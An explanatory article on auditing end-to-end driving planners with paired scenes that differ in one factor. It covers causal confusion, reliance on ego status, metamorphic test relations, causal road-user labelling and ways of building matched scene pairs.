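# Auditing Driving Models with Paired Scenes That Differ in One Factor

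## How a driving model can be right for the wrong reason

A paired-scene audit tests a driving model with two scenes that differ in only one factor. In an invented example, both images show a street in daylight with a car standing still in the lane, fifteen metres ahead, but the car's tail lights are lit in the first image and dark in the second. The model stops in the first scene and drives on in the second. A sound driver would stop both times, because a standing car blocks the lane whether or not its lights are on. Someone who saw only the first image would call the model's decision correct and miss that it depended on the tail lights. Researchers have found faults of this kind in real models.

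The factor is the single thing that differs within a pair, here the tail lights. The expected response is how a sound driver's decision should change, if at all, when the factor changes. The auditor writes it down before the test, and here it is "no change". A legitimate cue is a good reason for the decision in the scene at hand, such as the car blocking the lane. A spurious cue is something the model relies on that accompanied the right decision in the training data but is not a reason for it. The same object can be either, depending on the scene. If the car ahead were moving and its rear lights suddenly brightened, that would be a good reason to slow down.

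### Learning by copying a driver

The planner is the model, or part of a model, that outputs the car's manoeuvre or future path. In traditional systems, it uses the output of separate modules that detect objects and predict how they will move. An end-to-end planner does all of this in one network. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) defines it as a network that learns by imitation to turn camera frames into a trajectory.

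Imitation learning trains a driving model on recordings of somebody driving. Each recorded moment t holds an observation Xₜ, usually camera frames and the car's own speed, and the driver's action Aₜ, such as steering or braking. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network π to match the recorded actions by minimising the average of ℓ(π(Xₜ), Aₜ) over all recorded moments, where ℓ measures the mismatch between two actions. On the road, the car carries out the action π(Xₜ) that the network outputs for the current observation.

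The training error measures only how closely a network matches the driver's actions, so it doesn't reflect the driver's reasons. Suppose that in nearly every recorded stop behind another car, that car's tail lights were lit. A network that brakes for red lights will then match the driver about as well as one that brakes for a short gap, and training gives little reason to prefer the second. It may well produce the first, since two bright red patches are easier to pick out of an image than a distance. The network that brakes for red lights does worse only on the few recorded stops behind a car with its tail lights off, and these have little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of frames.

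*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a planner's training depends on what the image contains at the moment of braking. The researchers trained a planner in the driving simulator CARLA on demonstrations from a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state. By default, this program slowed for pedestrians who were still hidden behind a parked vehicle. The researchers changed it to brake later and harder, about four metres short of a pedestrian in plain view. Planners trained on the new demonstrations hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the program's own rate of hitting them had not changed. The researchers think this was probably because the later braking gave the network a clear signal to learn from. When the program braked early, there was often no pedestrian in view, so the network had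 to link the braking to whatever else was in the frame.

A driving model can also learn by copying something other than a human driver. The camera planner in *DriveZero* (2026) learns from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The planner can still pick up spurious cues, because it trains on recorded frames to match the teacher's trajectories and never receives the structured scene description that the teacher uses.

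### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account of this fault. Causal confusion occurs when a model trained to imitate drivers learns correlates of their actions instead of the causes. The paper illustrates this with two models that have identical networks. Model A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver presses the brake. Model B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models match the recordings well, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A has learned to brake only when the indicator is on.

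The failure comes from feedback between the model's actions and its input. In the recordings, the brake indicator lights up when the human driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so a lit indicator predicts braking in the current frame very well. The same pattern holds in held-out recordings, so the validation error is also low. Once the model drives, its own actions control the indicator. If the light is off, the model does not brake, so the light stays off, even when a pedestrian steps into the road. Adding the indicator as an input makes the model drive worse because the light is a consequence of the driver's braking and predicts it better than the view of the road does.

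The dashboard example is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five much simpler control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the learner also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a small symbol drawn on the game screen. In the "original" version, that information was absent or replaced by noise. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Learners with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they had lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

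The paper's evidence on driving comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and collided more often (6.49 times against 3.38). The collision figures vary widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), and the comparison does not isolate which part of the history made the driving worse, so the results are consistent with causal confusion but do not prove it.

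In MountainCar, the researchers tested whether statistics on the demonstrations alone could separate the causes of the expert's action from the added nuisance variable. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654, so correlation could not tell them apart. After the researchers accounted for the previous time step, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would have implied that none of them was a cause. The researchers therefore used intervention. They trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, tried different subsets in the task itself, and kept those that earned the most reward. An auditor usually cannot retrain a finished model this way, but can still change one part of the input and observe the output.

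Later work has studied more realistic conditions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the original experiments used simplified environments with the nuisance cue added by hand. It studies learners that recover the previous action from an ordinary sequence of observations and repeat it. The best-known form in driving is the inertia problem, in which a planner that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists these and several other instances, and notes a dissenting view that blames covariate shift, meaning that a learner's own driving takes it into situations the recordings lack. The paper also finds that no remedy for one instance has yet been shown to work on another.

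### Why ordinary scores miss the fault

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded scenes, and its decisions don't affect what happens next. The usual score is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the model's decisions change the scenes that follow. A closed-loop test can reveal causal confusion that an open-loop test misses. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says that confused agents have low open-loop error but perform poorly once deployed.

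In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested VAD, an end-to-end planner that uses both cameras and ego status, which is the car's own state of motion, such as its speed, acceleration and rate of turning. They altered one input at a time on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The distances and collision rates below are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

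| Input | Distance from recorded path (m) | Collision rate (%) | Object-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, unaltered | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 |
| VAD, all camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 |
| VAD, speed reading set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 45.5 |
| Small network with ego status and route command, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | none |

When given blank images, the planner VAD detected nothing, yet its planned path was on average only nine centimetres further from the human driver's. A small network that had never received an image planned paths slightly closer to the human driver's than the full planner did. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the data. In 73.9% of nuScenes the car drives straight ahead, so a planner can do well there by continuing as before.

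Speed is a legitimate cue, since any sensible path for the next three seconds begins from the current speed, and a planner given a false reading should go wrong. The damning row is the one with blank images, where the distance score barely changed. The cameras did contribute something, since blanking the images raised the collision rate by more than half, from a very low base, and raised the rate at which planned paths crossed the kerb from 2.47% to 3.71%. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics-based audit, found the same insensitivity when suppressing the planner's reliance on irrelevant road users shifted the open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres.

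Newer models and benchmarks have only partly solved the problem. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues redesigned a planner so that one branch works from the scene without ego status. When the speed reading was set to zero, the planner's open-loop error still rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, compared with a rise from 0.61 to 5.54 metres for their version of VAD. In closed loop, the same false reading lowered both planners' driving scores by about 30 points. The redesigned planner drives better, but it keeps much of the old dependence on ego status.

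In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the blank-camera idea to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasons. Removing the images raised its open-loop error by 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. The effect was larger in closed loop, where the safety score fell by 14.6%. However, small differences on this test are weak evidence, because the model already collided in 76.6% of the simulated scenarios with its camera working, and one way of scrambling the visual input raised the safety score by 8.0%. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained their own models and found that one given only text about the car's motion, history and route planned at least as well as one that also had images.

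Newer benchmarks score a planner on collisions, progress and staying on the road instead of its distance from the human driver's path. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a planner must attend to traffic to score well on them. They replaced its current camera images with stored image features from earlier drives through the same place, which hold the road layout but not the current cars or signal colours. On NAVSIM, which asks for a single four-second plan, the planner scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with memories and 72.9 with neither. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes, it scored 61.0, 34.7 and 11.6. They suggest that memories work so well on NAVSIM because the recorded speed and acceleration often show that the human driver has already begun to brake, so the planner need only continue. Closed-loop testing does not by itself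 solve the problem. On a third benchmark, also closed-loop but with mostly straight routes, the planner scored 32.2 with memories and 36.4 with cameras.

In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), however, a driving VLA model trained without any ego state lost only 0.629 of its 86.827 points on NAVSIM, so a competent planner can evidently do without that shortcut. But retraining without an input only measures how replaceable the input is. An auditor has to judge a finished model, and measuring how much that model depends on an input requires tampering with the input in the model itself.

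*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA model that writes out its reasoning. On recorded scenes with a stationary object somewhere ahead, 2.5% of the model's planned paths ran into the object. Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and no braking was necessary. The researchers then built simulated scenes with an obstacle in the car's own lane, and paired each with an otherwise identical scene without the obstacle. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The obstacle was easy to decode from the network's internal visual representation, yet the car's recent motion influenced the planned speed far more than the camera images did, about twelve times as much on clips of unusual events. Recorded drives rarely reveal this problem because human drivers seldom get into a position where they must brake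 for something standing in their lane.

### What a pair can show

The tail-light model changed its decision when it should have kept it. Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite fault, responding far too weakly to a factor that mattered. An average score over recorded scenes can hide both faults. Paired scenes are two driving scenes that are the same except for one chosen factor, so comparing the model's decisions on them shows how it responds to that factor.

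Often only one scene of a pair is a recording. The other is a counterfactual image, edited or generated to show the same scene with the factor changed. The term comes from a way of explaining decisions, in which a counterfactual states how the world would have to differ for the outcome to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Such a statement concerns the facts a decision depends on, and checking it doesn't require looking inside the system that made the decision. For driving, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asks how to modify a scene so that the car keeps going instead of stopping. Some methods, such as OCTET, search for such a modification automatically. In an audit, the auditor more often picks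 the factor first and then looks at what the model does.

Adversarial perturbations also alter an image and flip a decision, but they don't show an auditor whether the model was relying on the tail lights or on the gap to the car. In the usual form, an attacker computes a change δ to the pixels of an image x that keeps every pixel's change below a small bound ε and makes the model's output for x + δ differ from its output for x. A person comparing the two images sees the same street and the same car with the same lights, so the model's decision should always stay the same. A flip proves that the network is unstable under a specially computed disturbance.

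A one-factor change is visible, has a name and could happen on a real road, and sometimes it should change the model's decision. If an auditor replaces a green signal with a red one, a model that drives on has failed. An edit can also introduce unintended changes. Software that darkens a pair of tail lights may leave faint traces in the surrounding pixels, and a model could respond to those traces while the auditor attributes the response to the lights.

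## Choosing what to vary and stating the expected response

An audit begins with choosing a factor to vary. Good candidates include things that often accompany braking or stopping in recorded driving, since these can lead to causal confusion, and factors that the usual scores ignore. In one *DriveZero* experiment, the planner's rate of running red lights fell from 3.88% to 2.03% after training with an added objective for obeying them, but all six of its scores on the nuPlan benchmark fell too. The benchmark does not count red-light violations, so anyone choosing between the two planners by score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

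### The four outcomes of a pair

A pair can end in four ways, depending on whether the decision should change and whether it does.

| | The decision changes | The decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| It should change | Pass | Fail: blindness to a legitimate cue |
| It should stay the same | Fail: reliance on a spurious cue | Pass |

Blindness here refers only to the decision, so Alpamayo-1.5 would fail in this way even though it represented the obstacles internally.

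An audit needs pairs from both rows, because a model that never changes its decision passes every pair in the bottom row. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models on recorded street scenes with and without a nearby pedestrian. When the pedestrian required no reaction, the paper scored each model by exp(−D/0.5), where D is the average distance in metres between the model's two planned paths. A model that ignores pedestrians plans the same path twice, so D is zero and it gets the highest possible score, 1. The paper therefore considers this score together with results from scenes where the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's position. There were 787 such cases across the six models, and the pedestrian's presence both moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only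 15 of them (1.9%).

The expected response also has to name a direction, such as "slower" or "further from the pedestrian". At the recorded speeds, Yang and colleagues found 121 cases in which the pedestrian clearly changed the plan. The new plan left more clearance in 43 of them and less in 42. One model, SimLingo, moved towards the pedestrian more than twice as often as away. A test that required only some change in the plan would have passed all 121 cases.

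### Tail lights and traffic signals

Suppose two scenes differ only in whether the brake lights of the car ahead are lit. In both, the model's car is following twenty metres behind at 50 km/h. A good driver who sees the brake lights lit lifts off the accelerator and gets ready to brake, so the model should plan a lower speed in that scene. If it plans the same speed in both, it is failing to respond to a cue it should use.

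If the lit brake lights belong to a car parked one lane over, the expected response is to keep driving in both scenes. A model that stops has relied on a spurious cue. However, lit brake lights suggest that somebody is in the parked car and may pull out, so a careful driver might leave it a little more room. The auditor can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a street with a barrier between the lanes, or can define the expected response to allow slight slowing but not stopping.

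The rear lamps can also be lit on a car ahead that isn't slowing. Its tail lights stay on at dusk and give the model no reason to change speed. Brake lights are harder to judge, because the driver may be resting a foot on the pedal or holding a steady speed downhill. If the recent frames show a constant gap, it is reasonable for the model to ease off, but not to stop in the middle of traffic.

The expected response to a traffic signal also depends on which lane it controls. If the road is clear and there is enough distance to stop, changing the signal for the model's own lane from green to red should change the decision from go to stop. If the signal that turns red controls a separate turning lane, the decision should stay at go. The red disc may look the same and appear at almost the same place in the image in both cases, and a model that stops for any red disc passes the first pair but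 fails the second.

Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, trained a VLA model to identify the signal that applies to its own path. Their training method reduced how often the model overshot the stop line at red from 7.3% to 6.8%, but raised how often it stopped falsely at green from 3.2% to 3.9%. A test of red lights alone would have shown only the improvement. These rates come from ordinary recordings, not paired scenes, and they don't show what the model was responding to when it stopped at green.

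A scene with a green signal and a stopped car ahead can belong to two pairs. In the first, the auditor changes the signal from red to green and leaves the car in place, and the model should stay stopped because the car blocks the lane. In the second, the auditor keeps the signal green and removes the car, and the model should go. A model that learned "green means go" from clear junctions fails the first pair because it has not learned that the way must also be clear.

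### Rules from traffic law and software testing

In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes. The tester transforms a source test into a follow-up test and compares the two outputs. For a driving model f, a source image x and an edited image T(x), the relation is f(T(x)) ≈ f(x) if the edited factor should not affect the output. If the factor should slow the car, the speed in f(T(x)) should be lower than in f(x).

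The tester doesn't need to know the right output for the original scene, which is useful in driving because nobody can list the correct steering angle for every frame. But *MarMot* (2023) points out that a model can satisfy the expected relation between the two outputs and still be wrong. For example, a model that drives into a stopped car whether the car's tail lights are on or off satisfies "no change". For an audit, it is safer to write down the expected decision for each scene, which here is "stop" in both.

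*DeepTest* (2017) used an early relation for driving models, which was that the steering angle should not change significantly when the same image appears under different lighting or weather. The paper warned that a strict version would raise many false alarms and a permissive one would miss real faults. It based the tolerance on the model's errors on the original images, which has the odd effect of allowing an inaccurate model larger steering changes than an accurate one.

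Relations can also conflict. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car should slow down when day turns to night. This is compatible with the rule in *DeepTest*, which concerns steering rather than speed, but it contradicts a general rule that lighting should not matter. Yang and colleagues treated a night-style darkening of the image as an edit that should leave the plan unchanged. On average, it moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did. Some of that movement could have been a sensible reduction in speed, which weakens the comparison as evidence of a fault.

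Under another relation in the 2025 study, a car avoiding an obstacle should steer the same way when the tester adds more road users. This holds only if none of them is where the car was about to swerve.

Traffic law is a more authoritative source for some factors. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite 38 rules from German rulebooks and 72 from Californian ones as test relations with a "given", a "when" and a "then". The rule that drivers must stop at a steady red light became: given a car approaching an intersection, when the tester adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. This version omits an important condition, that the light must control the car's own lane. The car may also already be braking behind a queue and have no need to slow further.

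The law also varies by place. Drivers in California may turn right at a red light after stopping unless a sign forbids it, while in Germany they generally need a sign that allows it. Many factors an auditor would like to test, such as the tail lights of a parked car, have no rule to look up.

### Asking people which road users matter

Where no rule exists, an auditor can ask people. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this on a large scale for motion forecasting, in which a model predicts where a vehicle will go. It used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which stores road users as tracks of positions on a map instead of as images. The models predicted the path of the recording car itself, which makes the task similar to planning.

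Labellers watched 20-second clips and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. The researchers told them to include anyone they were unsure about, because wrongly deleting a road user would spoil the test. Five people labelled each scene, and the researchers counted a road user as causal if at least one labeller had marked it. About 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one labeller. Even with this rule, on average only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal.

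The researchers then deleted road users from the data and ran the models again. Each model produced six paths, and its error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. For six versions of three model designs, the table shows how much this error changed, in either direction, as a percentage of the model's original error.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error (m) | Range across models (%) |
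|---|---|---|
| All non-causal | 0.131 | 25–38 |
| As many non-causal as there were causal | 0.051 | 8–16 |
| All stationary | 0.089 | 14–25 |
| All causal | 0.145 | 26–42 |

Deleting non-causal road users, the people and vehicles that no labeller thought relevant, changed the error almost as much as deleting causal ones. Much of this effect came from the number deleted, since most road users in a scene are non-causal. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the causal ones had nearly three times the effect. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by up to eight metres. In one scene, a model predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road after the researchers deleted the non-causal traffic.

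The averages alone would have hidden most of the change in the forecasts. For the model MultiPath++, deleting all non-causal road users raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, while the typical change in a single scene was 0.141 metres. The forecast improved in 43% of scenes, which offset much of the added error in the others. The test of causal road users has a different limitation, because the researchers had no recording of what the car would have done without them and could only compare the new forecast with the old path.

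Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations, including overfitting and the rarity of nearly empty scenes in training. They also found that some forecasts no longer followed the road layout after the other vehicles were removed, and suspect that the models had been using those vehicles to infer where the road was. The models also had a detailed map, which is a better guide to where the road runs than parked cars are.

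Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticised the original benchmark's labels. The labellers were not expected to trace indirect influences, such as the first car in a queue braking and eventually slowing the fifth. They also judged road users one at a time, whereas the test deleted all those judged irrelevant at once. In a crowd simulator, removing more than two individually irrelevant neighbours often changed the simulated walker's course. Some of the benchmark's "should not change" pairs may therefore have had the wrong expected response. On the researchers' own simulated pairs, recent forecasting models were already fairly resistant to irrelevant neighbours but handled indirect influences poorly.

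Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a case where removing one vehicle at a time is misleading. A car waiting to turn left yields to two approaching vehicles. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still blocks the turn, so both appear irrelevant. They instead add each vehicle alone to an empty road and measure how far it shifts the plan of Autoware, an open-source driving system. This solves the left-turn case but would miss a vehicle that matters only in combination with another, such as one in the next lane when the car's own lane is blocked.

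Lusvarghi and colleagues also replace the human labeller with the planner, and report a case where the results differ. When a vehicle stops before the junction to give way, Autoware's plan doesn't change, although an earlier dataset labelled such a vehicle as important. They consider the planner's result more accurate, but they had given Autoware the vehicle's true future path, and a human driver can't be certain that the other car will stop. A planner's response also can't serve as an independent standard for auditing that same planner.

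Newer forecasters separate the two groups better. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletions on two of them. Removing non-causal road users changed the error by 12.7% and 17.0%, and removing causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. They trained on a fifth of the data, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2022. In a separate experiment, they trained the same network five times from different random starting points. Which road users helped the forecast varied among the five copies almost as much as chance would predict, so an audit of one trained model may not hold for the next version, even with the same design and data.

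*Curb Your Attention* (2024) trains a forecaster to ignore non-causal road users and finds it more robust when those road users are deleted. The paper cautions that such a result means little without also knowing how much the model attends to other road users at all. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) applies the distinction between causal and non-causal road users to traffic simulators, checking how realistically they move the ones that affect the car.

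### When factors travel together

In a single image, an auditor can switch on a car's brake lights and change nothing else. In video, the lights normally come on as the car begins to slow, the gap closes and the car grows larger in the image. "One factor" could then mean the lights, the slowing, or both together. If the auditor varies both and the model slows down, the model has responded correctly, but the pair doesn't show whether it used the lights or the closing gap. Four clips can separate these cues by combining brake lights on or off with the car ahead slowing or holding its speed.

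| Car ahead | Brake lights dark | Brake lights lit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Carry on | Ease off at most |
| Slows down | Slow down | Slow down, perhaps sooner |

Comparing the clips along a row shows the effect of the brake lights, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of the car ahead slowing. A model that slows only when the brake lights are on will hit a slowing car whose lights have failed. A model that responds only to the closing gap is safer, but it misses the early warning the lights provide.

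An experiment can produce the unusual combinations. In *Investigating the Cognitive Response of Brake Lights in Initiating Braking Action* (2025), participants sat behind a real brake-light unit while a motorway video played, and the lights came on at random intervals, unconnected to any slowing. The researchers had told participants to brake whenever they saw the lights, so the experiment shows that brake lights can be separated from slowing, but not how drivers normally weigh the two.

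Signal colour also tends to vary with other factors, such as the car's speed. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed traffic lights from images. Removing red lights shifted the planned path by 0.758 metres on average, and removing green ones shifted it by 0.229 metres. But the car is usually standing still at a red light and moving at a green one, so an auditor would have to compare scenes in which the car's speed is the same to attribute the difference to colour.

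### Pedestrians who differ only in appearance

If two scenes show a person stepping into the road and differ only in that person's skin tone or clothing, the expected response is to stop in both, as a good driver would. If the scenes differ in age and the person is still on the pavement, the expected responses can differ, because a child is more likely than an adult to run out. The model may reasonably slow down more for the child, but it should never slow down less.

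In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests in text. They turned street images into 3,157 written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, removed any mention of personal traits, and then made versions that differed only in one added description. General-purpose language models, not trained driving planners, decided whether the car should stop. The small open model Qwen-3 stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female but only 10% of those described as paralysed. It stopped in 92% of scenes with no mention of gender, so adding a description could itself lower the rate, and the fairest comparison is between one description and another. The other models generally stopped in nearly every scene. Where GPT-4o's differences were statistically significant, they were about half a percentage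 point.

Yoldas and colleagues had no paired images, because photographs of the same street with only the pedestrian's traits changed are hard to obtain. They asked each vision-language model to guess the pedestrian's traits and, separately, to decide whether to stop, then compared the answers across different photographs. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it judged fair-skinned and none of those it judged dark-skinned. The photographs also differed in many other ways, and the researchers consider this test less robust than their text test.

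Clothing is easier to vary, and there is paired evidence from real cars. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, describes tests of automatic emergency braking with a pedestrian dummy. According to Carscoops, three 2023 models approached the dummy at 25 mph while it wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips, and the results differed widely between cars. Carsales reported that some systems performed worse in the dark with reflective strips than with plain black clothing. This is a fault in the car's actual braking, but the test can't show whether the sensors missed the dummy or the software detected it and failed to brake.

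Most other work on appearance concerns detectors, which only locate people in an image. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on real street photographs. The share of people missed was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults, while the gaps were 1.19% for gender and 0.44% for skin tone. The photographs were not paired, so the gap for children may partly reflect their smaller size in the image.

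A simulation study, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), came closer to a paired design by filling a virtual town with one type of pedestrian at a time. Detectors again detected small pedestrians less often, while skin tone and gender made little difference. But the simulated people were almost fully clothed, so changing their skin tone altered only the face and hands. *AutoTrust* (2024) instead compared how accurately vision-language models answered questions about different groups of pedestrians, and some models did 5 to 10% better on younger people than on older ones.

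These detector and question-answering results do not show how a planner would treat the same pedestrians. A planner may stop because the car in front has stopped, even if its detector missed the pedestrian, and it may drive on towards a pedestrian the detector found.

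## Building the pairs from real footage, simulation and image editing

After writing down the factor and the expected response, the auditor can get the paired scenes in three ways. The first is to search recorded drives for two scenes that nearly match. Real scenes contain no editing faults, but two of them never match exactly in everything except the factor. The second is to build both scenes in a simulator, which gives that exact match, though the road may not look real. The third is to edit a single recording. This keeps the real street, but the software may change more than the auditor asked for.

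### Matching two real scenes

To find pairs in recorded footage, the auditor first runs every frame through an image-recognition network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Frames that look alike usually have similar embeddings. The common measure is cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when the embeddings u and v point in the same direction. The auditor keeps the pairs above some threshold, drops those in which the car's speed or route differs, and checks the rest by eye for pairs that differ only in the chosen factor.

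In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 60 pairs of similar scenes from the front-camera images of three public datasets, using a similarity threshold of 0.9. Two experienced drivers independently chose the best action for each image from options such as driving straight on, slowing down or staying still, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then asked the same question of nine general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images but don't plan a path.

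Tang and colleagues compare how often a model gets both images of a pair right with the rate expected if its successes on the two were independent. For a model with accuracy p on single images, that expected rate is p², or 49% at 70% accuracy. They treat an observed rate well below p² as a sign that irrelevant cues shared by the two scenes are influencing the decision.

| Model | Single images right, p (%) | p² (%) | Both images right (%) |
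|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 37.5 | 14.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 42.9 | 18.4 | 10.7 |
| Llama 11B | 32.1 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Llama 90B | 32.1 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Llava 7B | 44.6 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Llava 72B | 48.2 | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Phi 6B | 43.8 | 19.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 39.3 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 44.6 | 19.9 | 10.7 |

Eight of the nine models had joint rates below p². The shortfall was statistically significant at the 5% level for three (Llama 11B, Llava 7B and Phi) and only at the 10% level for two more. The joint rates are all whole multiples of 1/56, which suggests that the researchers scored 56 of the 60 pairs. If so, Qwen 72B's shortfall is about five pairs.

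A shortfall means that a model that gets one scene right tends to get the other wrong. This happens with a model that can't tell the two scenes apart when the right answers differ, because it gives the same answer to both and gets at most one right. Such a model can still score up to 50% on single images. Llava 7B fits this description, since it was right on 44.6% of the images but never on both images of a pair.

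However, a model can show this shortfall without relying on a spurious cue. A model that answered "slow down" to every image would produce much the same figures, as would one that missed a distant red light because the image was too small. Uneven difficulty also lowers the joint rate. A model that is right 90% of the time on the easier scene of each pair and 50% on the harder one averages 70%, but it would get both right only 45% of the time if its answers were independent.

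Reaching p² also doesn't show that a model understands the scenes. A model that picks among six answers at random gets a sixth of single images right and a thirty-sixth of pairs, which is exactly p². For a competent model, p² may even be too low a bar, since two similar streets are often both easy or both difficult. An auditor learns more by recording both answers for every pair. Among pairs whose right answers differ, the share in which the model gave the same answer twice directly measures how often it missed the difference.

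The pairs can also differ in more than the one factor being audited. An embedding averaged over a whole image changes little when a small signal turns from green to red, so the search can find pairs that differ in the signal. But the embedding also changes little when a cyclist appears at the kerb or the car ahead moves up ten metres, so someone has to look at each pair and list every difference.

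That inspection takes the most effort, since the search needs little computing. Often the right pair doesn't exist. An auditor is unlikely to find two recordings of one street in the same light, with the same car stopped in the same place, its tail lights on in one and off in the other. Two frames from a single drive match better if they were taken just before and after a signal changes. But waiting cars start to move when the light turns green, so the auditor has only a short stretch of video to choose from.

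### Building the scenes in a simulator

In a simulator, the auditor sets up the road, the weather and every road user, saves that state, changes one thing and runs the model on both versions. Cercola and colleagues made their scenes with and without an obstacle this way. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, used the same method on a much larger scale, removing objects one at a time from more than 80,000 scenes in CARLA.

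Their planner, PlanT 2.0, has no camera. It receives a map of the road layout, the speed limit, a route, and a list of nearby objects with the class, position and heading of each. Removing a car therefore means deleting one entry from the list, which leaves no shadow or smudge behind. For each deletion, the researchers calculated

R = max(Δv / 2.0, d / 1.5),

where Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second and d is the average distance in metres between the two planned paths. They counted an object as relevant if R was greater than 1.

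The divisors come from a placebo test. PlanT's output depends on the order of the objects in its list, although the order has no meaning on the road. The researchers changed only the order and measured how far the plan moved. In 99% of cases, the planned speed changed by no more than 2.0 m/s and the path by no more than 1.5 metres, so they required a deletion to have a larger effect than that. These thresholds are high enough that an object that made the car slow down by 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), without changing its path, would count as irrelevant.

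Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the deletions to test whether attention weights show which inputs matter most to a model's output. These weights are numbers inside a network that govern how much information flows from each input to each output, and engineers often use them to rank inputs by importance. If that ranking were reliable, an auditor could run the model once and read the weights instead of building pairs.

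The table gives the results for a method that adds up the weights across the whole network. The middle columns show how many of the relevant objects it found at its most inclusive setting. The last column shows how often the object it picked was relevant at its strictest setting, when it picked only one.

| Road | Found when one object was relevant (%) | Found when two were relevant (%) | Picked object was relevant (%) |
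|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3 | no such scenes | 27.9 |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5 | 48.6 | 25.1 |
| Junction, single lane | 85.5 | 48.1 | 52.0 |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

The weights tend to favour the vehicle directly ahead, which explains both the high figures and the low ones. On a simple road, if any vehicle is relevant, it is usually that one. When two objects mattered, the method found about half of them on average. In one junction scene, it picked out a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the planner's path. The researchers suggest that this tendency comes from PlanT's training, because the rule-based driver it imitates sets its speed by the object in front.

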